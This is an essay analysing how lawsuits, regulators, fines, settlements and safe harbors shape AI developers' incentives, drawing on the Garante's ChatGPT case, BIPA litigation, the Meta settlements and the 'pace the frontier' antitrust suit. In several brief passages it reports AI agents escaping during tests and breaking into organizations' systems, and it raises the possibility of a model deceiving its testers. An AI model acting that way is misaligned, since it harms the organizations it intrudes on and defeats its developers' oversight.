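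The European Commission's AI Office has even broader powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, access models and require developers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

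Companies do not always cooperate with such demands. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A regulator also has to know that an incident has occurred. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

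Staffing also limits the AI Office. The unit that uses these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each person works 1,700 hours a year, the unit has about 61,000 hours a year to cover all the general-purpose models on the European market. The lawyers for Facebook's users in Illinois spent about 30,000 hours litigating over a single feature. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

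Texas hired private lawyers for its case against Meta in return for a share of the proceeds. One of the firms, Keller Postman, had brought the mass arbitrations against DoorDash and Amazon under an earlier name. The settlement set aside up to $225 million of Meta's first payment for outside lawyers. Hiring lawyers this way gives a state the resources of a class action firm, but it also gives the state's lawyers the same reason to pursue rich defendants and to prefer large payments to changes in conduct.

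### Stopping a product first

An order can work much faster than a fine, as Italy's experience with ChatGPT shows. On March 20, 2023, a data breach exposed information about some ChatGPT users. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, introduced an age check and let people object to the use of their data for training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The objection form was available throughout the EU (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). A damages claim could hardly have produced these changes so quickly.

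The fine took much longer and achieved much less. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. A Rome court suspended the payment in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the decision a year later.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) based its judgment on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of the formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's new subsidiary in Dublin. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. The court held instead that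 the Garante should have transferred the pending case to Ireland.

Two legal scholars cited by PPC Land noted that the court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Under the court's reasoning, a foreign developer can take a case away from a national regulator by opening an office elsewhere in the EU before the regulator decides. OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing Ireland, but the rule gives companies a reason to move while a case is pending.

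The Garante's decision was the only final one that any European data protection authority had adopted about ChatGPT's launch. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Fines evidently have to survive much of the same litigation as damages claims and can take as long.

Ireland's regulator changed a developer's conduct without a fine. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on the public posts of users in the EU. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. A German consumer association that sought a similar order against Meta in 2025 lost. The cases differ, because X agreed before the court had ruled and Meta had improved its terms before it started training. Still, a developer has particular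 reason to settle with an authority it will have to deal with for years.

A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the AI Office could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would immediately end a developer's European revenue from the model, while a damages claim might take years to cost it anything. But the Commission has not yet recalled a model, and legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's break-ins at all. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission may open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

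### Money, politics and people who cannot sue

Regulators' financial penalties vary widely. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and it obtained $5 billion from Facebook only because the company was already under an order. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted every customer OpenAI had misled about safety, the total could reach billions. The AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer would need annual turnover of $50 billion for such a fine to match the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

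State attorneys general can obtain far more when they act together. In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Meta will pay states at least $12.1 billion over harm to young users of Instagram and Facebook, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Meta must also submit to an independent auditor and meet numerical accuracy limits when it estimates users' ages, and these obligations last ten years (ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*). The case concerned social media rather than AI models, but few private settlements impose such detailed supervision for so long.

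Whether a state sues depends partly on who holds office. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, advertised the Meta and Google settlements while running for the US Senate. An elected official has reason to sue famous companies from other states, and by mid-2024 Texas had announced biometric suits only against Meta and Google. A small Texas employer with a fingerprint clock therefore had little to fear, while similar employers in Illinois faced hundreds of class actions. Political ambition can lead officials of either party to sue. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit by Florida's Republican attorney general, and a Democrat brought the California suit.

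Private lawyers choose cases by what they expect to earn, so a change of government affects them less than it affects regulators. Politics can still affect them, as the 2024 amendment to BIPA showed.

Regulators' clearest advantage is that they can act for people who have no practical way to sue. An attorney general is not a party to OpenAI's arbitration agreement and does not need to show that each person suffered a concrete injury. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, who may know of dangers long before anyone is harmed. However, the people protected usually receive no money. After the lawyers' share, most of Meta's first payment to Texas went into the state's general revenue.

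### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of liability on AI developers. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they have faced lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity at the same time. The worst accidents are also too rare for statistical comparison. The closest measurements come from other industries.

The best evidence on regulators comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses that the agency could have inspected but had not. The inspected businesses had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. Because the agency chose at random, other differences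 between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

Employers also pay for injuries through workers' compensation, which resembles strict liability with fixed awards. Larger employers pay higher premiums if their safety records are worse. Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimated in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* that US workplace deaths would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. This effect looks larger than that of the inspections, but it is the effect of a whole system of payments rather than a single inspection. The estimate also comes from comparing workers with different benefits, so other differences between them could have affected it.

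Both findings concern familiar, frequent injuries, so they apply better to AI failures such as data leaks, which companies know how to prevent and which happen often enough to affect their costs. They apply less well to a model that might deceive its testers. An inspector knows to look for an unguarded machine, but nobody has an equally reliable checklist for that kind of deception.

Research on doctors suggests that the content of a legal standard can matter more than the size of the award. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, studied states that began judging doctors by national standards instead of local custom. The gap between those states' treatment rates and national rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that care improved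 when the new standard was more demanding, but no sign that it got worse when states capped damages.

This supports laws such as BIPA that tell companies exactly what to do. It gives less support to negligence suits over advanced AI, because developers have no settled professional standard that the threat of a suit could push them to follow. But doctors usually have insurance that pays the damages, so a cap on damages may matter less to them than to a developer paying from its own funds.

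Liability also affects which products companies invent. After patients with faulty jaw implants sued the companies that had supplied the materials, some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that implant patents then fell by about 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patents fell by about 14 percent when states limited doctors' liability, possibly because doctors who are less worried about being sued have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer.

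Both effects could occur with AI. Developers might stop supplying models to risky businesses, while hospitals and banks that are liable for an AI system's mistakes might pay more for a reliable one. Neither study measured injuries, so we can't tell from them whether patients were safer overall.

Studies of the GDPR are closer to the subject, but they measure the effects of the whole law, mostly before the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to damages. Fear of regulators probably explains more of their results than fear of private claims. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology providers for visitors from the EU. Most of the reduction disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators had scrutinized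 most. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable US firms two years after the GDPR took effect.

These results suggest that data law can change conduct and that the change lasts longer where companies expect enforcement. An AI developer may respond less than an ordinary website because it needs large amounts of data to build its product. No comparable study of BIPA appears to exist. Researchers could compare how often companies in Illinois and other states asked for consent before and after the 2024 amendment, which would be more informative than counting lawsuits.

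### What companies tell investors

Developers' statements to investors also indicate what worries them. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic said the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

Such warnings are weak evidence of changed conduct. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list every serious risk, because shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Its lawyers may list a danger that its engineers have done nothing to reduce.

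Executives' omissions may also be revealing. The day after Texas announced the $1.4 billion settlement, Meta warned investors about "increasing legal and regulatory headwinds" in Europe and the United States, but according to Swift, neither its chief executive nor its chief financial officer mentioned the settlement on the earnings call. Meta had just reported quarterly revenue of $39.1 billion, so the settlement equaled about three days' revenue. Investors may already have expected it, but a payment of that size is unlikely to change the plans of a company that rich unless it comes with restrictions.

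### How lawsuits and investigations affect each other

Private lawsuits can help public enforcement, which a comparison of the two as rivals leaves out. A year after a judge approved the Illinois settlement, Texas sued Meta over the same feature. By then, the private plaintiffs had spent years showing how the software worked, and the settlement had shown that Facebook would pay to avoid a trial. Without their case, Texas might have left its own law unused for longer.

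A private suit can also bring in a regulator within weeks. After the Raines sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed the case with Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by their response (Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). OpenAI introduced parental controls that month. Bonta also had influence over whether OpenAI could reorganize its business, so the company had reasons to satisfy him that were unrelated to any damages the Raines might win.

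Regulators can also help private claimants when their findings reduce the cost of suing. In collective actions, EU law lets claimants use an authority's final decision as evidence of an infringement. The Rome judgment therefore took away the only such decision available to Europeans who might sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch. The Garante has removed that decision from its website (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024)). California's suit could instead make private claims easier. If it reveals whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in the 80 incidents, organizations that never noticed an intrusion could learn that they have a claim.

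Regulators can also make private claims harder to win. Under pressure from the Irish authority, Meta gave users a better way to object to AI training, and the Cologne court then counted their ability to object in Meta's favor. The regulator's work probably protected more people than a damages award would have, but it also helped Meta argue that it had done nothing wrong.

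## Where liability pushes developers in the wrong direction

A developer can lower its expected liability by preventing harm, but also by avoiding written records of what it knows, leaving a state, or settling on terms that let it continue the same conduct. The last three responses make people no safer, and some leave them worse off. Regulation also prompts most of these responses.

### Harms that are easy to count

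Suppose a developer has one free engineering team. The team could fix a weakness in the customer database and avoid $5 million of expected harm, or isolate the tests of autonomous agents and avoid $20 million. Customers can easily prove a leak, so the developer would expect to pay $3 million of the $5 million. Most of the $20 million comes from a small chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company, so it would expect to pay only $2 million of that. The developer therefore fixes the database. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in 1991, in which people who are paid for the measurable part of a job neglect the rest.

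The first BIPA case to reach a jury shows how poorly damages can match the severity of harm. The railroad BNSF had truck drivers scan their fingerprints at the gates of its Illinois yards. In October 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, which came to $228 million at $5,000 each. The judge later threw out that amount because a jury should have decided it, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver. The drivers did not have to show that anyone had misused a fingerprint. Clearview has so far paid nothing to its class, although its customers can identify strangers from a photograph.

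Liability may also be leading AI developers to focus on harms that are easy to prove in court. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, which lawyers could count from a list, while the organizations that AI agents broke into may struggle to show a loss that courts compensate. If the threat of lawsuits leads a team to fix its database, this makes matters worse only if the team would otherwise have isolated its agents. If it would have built a new product instead, the threat at least got the database fixed.

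Regulators also prefer to pursue harms they can count, especially when the law sets penalties per violation. Italy's action against ChatGPT, for example, followed a data leak. Still, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks before anyone is hurt, which no damages claim can require.

### Products withheld from one state

In 2018, Google avoided state laws by withholding its portrait-matching feature from Illinois and Texas. Sony did the same in Illinois with its robot dog Aibo, which went on sale in the United States that year and uses face recognition to learn who its owners are. Sony's support pages say Aibo is not for sale or use in Illinois because of the state's rules. When Amazon added face recognition to its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon.

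If a million people in Illinois would use a feature that earns a company $1 from each, withdrawing it there costs the company $1 million. If the company offers it, those people could claim at least $1 billion under BIPA. The company is better off withdrawing the feature if it thinks the chance of having to pay that much is above 0.1 percent. People in other states still get the product unchanged.

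Defenders of BIPA reply that it bans none of these products and only requires notice and consent. This is a good answer in Google's case, because the person taking the selfie could consent on the phone. It works less well for Aibo, which also scans visitors and children, and hardly at all for a doorbell that scans whoever walks past. But if a company cannot ask the people it scans for consent, withdrawing the product may be what a consent law should achieve. Illinois residents lost a harmless game with museum portraits, but they also gained some protection from their neighbors' Ring cameras.

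Private lawsuits are not the only reason companies withhold products, since Google also stayed away from Texas, where only the state can sue. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulators. The size of the market probably matters more than who enforces the law. Illinois has less than 4 percent of the US population, so a company gives up little by leaving it. The EU has about 450 million people, and Meta did bring its AI assistant there in March 2025, after a long delay.

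### Research that becomes evidence

A company that studies the risks of its product creates documents that a plaintiff can later show to a jury. If the research finds a danger and the company does nothing, the documents help prove that the company knew, which can add punitive damages to the award. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that the company not do the research.

Lawsuits over social media have produced evidence that liability can push companies in the wrong direction. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta ran a study with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project. The school districts suing Meta say it buried the findings, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

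That dispute leaves Meta's motive unclear, but another ruling offers stronger evidence. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, held that Meta could not keep certain conversations with its lawyers secret. She found that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta called these routine legal discussions. A month earlier, former employees had told the Senate that lawyers also interfered with research on children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022.

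AI developers have similar reasons for caution, since the Raines and the San Francisco nonprofits both rely on companies' own records or statements. But Anthropic published its report on its agents' break-ins, so the fear of creating evidence does not always prevent disclosure. Developers also gain from candor, since customers, investors and their own researchers want to know what went wrong.

The main counterargument is that a company can be negligent for failing to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers were expected to know what an expert would know and had a duty to test their products. A developer that refused to look for dangers could face the same argument. However, the claimant would have to show what the missing research would have found, and ignorance seldom justifies punitive damages. The duty to test therefore encourages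 standard tests more than exploratory research, since a jury can see that a developer skipped a test all its rivals run, but not that it never investigated whether its model might deceive people in some unfamiliar way.

Regulators also use internal documents, and the states suing Meta relied heavily on them. But unlike private plaintiffs, regulators can require companies to do the research. The AI Act makes developers of the most capable models test them and report serious incidents, and California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. Companies may then do only the research the rules require, but they can't avoid it altogether.

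### Settlements that buy a release

Lawyers for a class usually receive a share of the money they recover, which can lead them to favor cash over changes to a product. Suppose a developer offers either $100 million in cash, or $60 million and a product change worth $80 million to the class. The second offer is worth $40 million more to the class before fees. But if the lawyers receive 25 percent of the cash, they make $25 million from the first offer and only $15 million from the second. If the change would cost the developer more than $40 million, the developer also does better with the first offer, and neither side has a financial reason to insist on the change.

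This concern arose with both Google's $62 million settlement over location data, which paid class members nothing, and the overturned deal that would have made Clearview's victims part-owners of the company. People have criticized Anthropic's settlement with authors from two directions. Anthropic complained in August 2025 that the judge's decision to certify the class put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025)). In December, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers filed a separate suit against Anthropic and five other AI companies, and said the settlement seemed to serve the companies rather than creators (Law360's *Carreyrou et al v. Anthropic PBC et al* (2025)).

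Both complaints may be right. A company facing $72 billion in damages can hardly risk a trial, even with a good defense, and settling for 2 percent of that sum can still be a bargain. But the settlement is a weak example of lawyers trading away a change in conduct. Judge Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the authors' lawyers had little leverage to change that practice.

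Judges can resist bad deals, as Donato did with Facebook's first offer, and reduce the lawyers' fee, as in the Anthropic case. Since 2005, defendants have also had to notify state attorneys general of proposed class settlements in federal court, which gives officials a chance to object. But a lower fee does not make lawyers care about the defendant's conduct. A judge could do more by basing part of the fee on changes that an independent expert has confirmed.

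Regulators settle on similar terms, as Texas did with Google. An attorney general who can announce a record sum has much the same reason to prefer cash as a class lawyer does.

### Four subscribers sue over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably in public that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

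The plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California, say the companies illegally agreed to "pace the frontier" (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs' theory is that subscribers pay partly for steady improvement, so they get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would if they competed. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

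A successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the loss, enough to make up for about two-thirds of violations going undetected. If an illegal agreement among developers cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the developers would owe $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one developer, and under a 1981 Supreme Court ruling that developer could not make the others contribute. A small developer might therefore hesitate to join even a sensible safety agreement with richer rivals.

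The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported the suit, but they have several possible defenses:

- **There was no agreement.** The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an agreement, because rivals often act alike independently. Public praise for an essay may not be a promise. Altman's reply is ambiguous. He welcomed federal safety requirements but added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.
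- **Nobody lost anything.** Only six days passed between the essay and the lawsuit. The subscribers would have to show that better models arrived later than they otherwise would have, or at least that this was likely to happen.
- **The companies were lobbying.** Competitors may jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept this and say they object only to a private deal.
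- **The agreement was reasonable.** Courts usually weigh a restraint's benefits to competition against its harms.

Safety is a weaker justification under the last defense than it might seem. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The companies would do better to argue that common safety standards make customers more willing to buy AI, which is a benefit to competition.

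The companies might also rely on arbitration clauses. In a separate case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A California judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The subscribers' case seems at least as hard to win on the merits, mainly because they must prove a loss. No judge appears to have ruled on it yet.

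Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because every email between two companies' safety teams could come out in discovery. Amodei foresaw this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. He has found little support so far, and regulators are adding to the deterrent. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called for deep suspicion of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he said this was his personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He fears that the two together would protect established companies from newcomers.

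Suspicion of agreements between rivals to go slower has a historical basis. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution to delay installing emission controls. The companies settled without admitting it. Such agreements can delay safety equipment as easily as dangerous products, so an outsider would need to check which activities the companies had agreed to slow down.

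### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copying its articles and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them for users. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The newspaper argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise have deleted.

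The order affected hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, although it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers. If someone told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI still had to keep it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's obligation to save new chats ended on September 26, after the two sides reached an agreement, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved.

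The two sides then disputed which conversations the newspapers could read. OpenAI said the *Times* first asked for 1.4 billion. In November Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The lawyers must keep the chats confidential. Removing names helps, but some people describe their lives in enough detail for a reader to recognize them.

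A court has to stop a defendant from erasing the evidence against it, but Wang could have done this by having OpenAI save a random sample of all new chats, including those that users later deleted. OpenAI could then have erased the deleted chats outside the sample. If one chat in 10,000 reproduced an article, a sample of a million would contain about 100 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent.

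The same conflict will arise in other cases, since a family suing over a chatbot needs the conversations as evidence. A regulator's investigation can also force a company to keep records, but European data protection authorities enforce limits on how long companies may hold data, so they have more reason to consider the users. In the copyright case, neither party represented the users, and Wang refused to let individual users join to object.

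### Caps and protection for research

Capping damages helps when they are out of proportion to the harm. Illinois did this by ending separate damages for each scan, and the EU's Court of Justice similarly removed the reward for manufactured access requests. A cap on each person's damages also weakens the pressure to settle a doubtful case. But a cap on total damages gives even a rich developer the incentives of one that couldn't pay a large judgment, which would push effort even further toward preventing ordinary harms.

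Protecting safety research is harder, because the same document can help a company prevent an accident and help a victim prove a case. Under US law, people suing after a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. This seems a good model for AI incidents because it lets investigators speak freely about causes without hiding what happened from the victims.

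Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a reason to look for problems in their own systems. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense does not apply when an injured person sues under ordinary tort law. The defense also seems too generous if a company can find a violation and leave it alone. A better version would protect a company only if it reported the problem and fixed it promptly.

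### Permission to cooperate

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, a request the Trump administration has dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Among outside critics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

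Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but it binds only the agency, so the four subscribers could still have sued even if the companies had held such a letter.

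Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. For instance, when competitors have notified the government of a joint research project, one federal law limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. This would suit companies that want to develop safety tests together. The law probably would not cover a promise to do less research, because it excludes most agreements that restrict what the partners do outside the project.

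Congress could extend the same treatment to exchanges of information about dangerous capabilities and security incidents, and require government approval for any agreement about pace. Companies would face less risk for sharing a warning, and an official would have to examine the agreements that most resemble a cartel. This would still require the official to be competent and independent, and one of the Chamber's experts doubted that today's agencies would do the job well.

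### Safe harbors and liability shields

A safe harbor protects a company from some claims if it follows specified practices. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense against certain data breach claims if their security follows a recognized standard. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, originally proposed a similar defense for AI developers certified by a private, state-licensed body.

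Whether this improves safety depends on what the company must do to qualify. In the earlier example, a $600,000 test would cut the company's risk of a $100 million accident from 2 to 1 percent. Suppose that victims always sue and win, and that the company can pay the damages.

| Law | What the company does | Expected cost to the company | Expected harm victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Tests | $1.6 million | None |
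| Protection if it does the test | Tests | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Protection if it publishes a safety report costing $50,000 | Publishes, does not test | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Full immunity | Nothing | None | $2 million |

If only 40 percent of victims recovered, the test-based safe harbor would help by making testing worthwhile, as a negligence rule does. But victims would lose their compensation, and the company would have no reason to take precautions the auditors had not thought of. Auditors whom developers choose and pay also have a reason to require little. Experts broadly agree on good practice in data security but not in the control of advanced AI, so a safe harbor suits data security better.

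An intermediate rule would protect audited companies only against punitive damages. Connecticut gives this protection to companies that follow recognized cybersecurity standards. Victims still recover their losses, and the company still benefits from taking other steps to prevent harm.

Illinois legislators considered a much broader shield in 2026. SB 3444 would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April, and Anthropic opposed it.

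The bill's incentives are almost backward. A developer would remain liable for an accident that injured one person but could escape liability for one that killed a hundred, even though pressure from customers and small lawsuits does least to prevent the larger accident. The exception for recklessness would also make researching risks legally riskier for the company. A developer that found a serious flaw and released the model anyway might be considered reckless, while one that had never looked could more easily claim it was only careless.

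Supporters of liability shields argue that lawsuits under differing state laws could bankrupt developers over harm that criminals cause with the developers' models. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House similarly asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of AI. This position has some merit because a developer cannot control everything its users do. But a developer can often make misuse harder, and courts applying ordinary negligence law already consider whether it took reasonable care to do so. A draft federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would instead let people sue developers for defective design. In California, since January 2026, a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

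Section 230 broadly shields online services from lawsuits over what their users post. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats and repeatedly asked the company to remove the posts. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that he could not sue America Online, even though the company knew about the posts. The shield helped online services grow, and many moderate their users' posts for commercial reasons. But a company with no such reason can leave a harmful post up without owing damages.

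Congress was more careful when lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. In 1986 it moved most injury claims to a fund that a tax on each dose now pays for. Injured children can still receive compensation, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a vaccine before anyone sells it. SB 3444 has neither a similar fund nor a requirement that a regulator approve the most dangerous models before release, and its shield for AI developers would be easier to defend if it had both.
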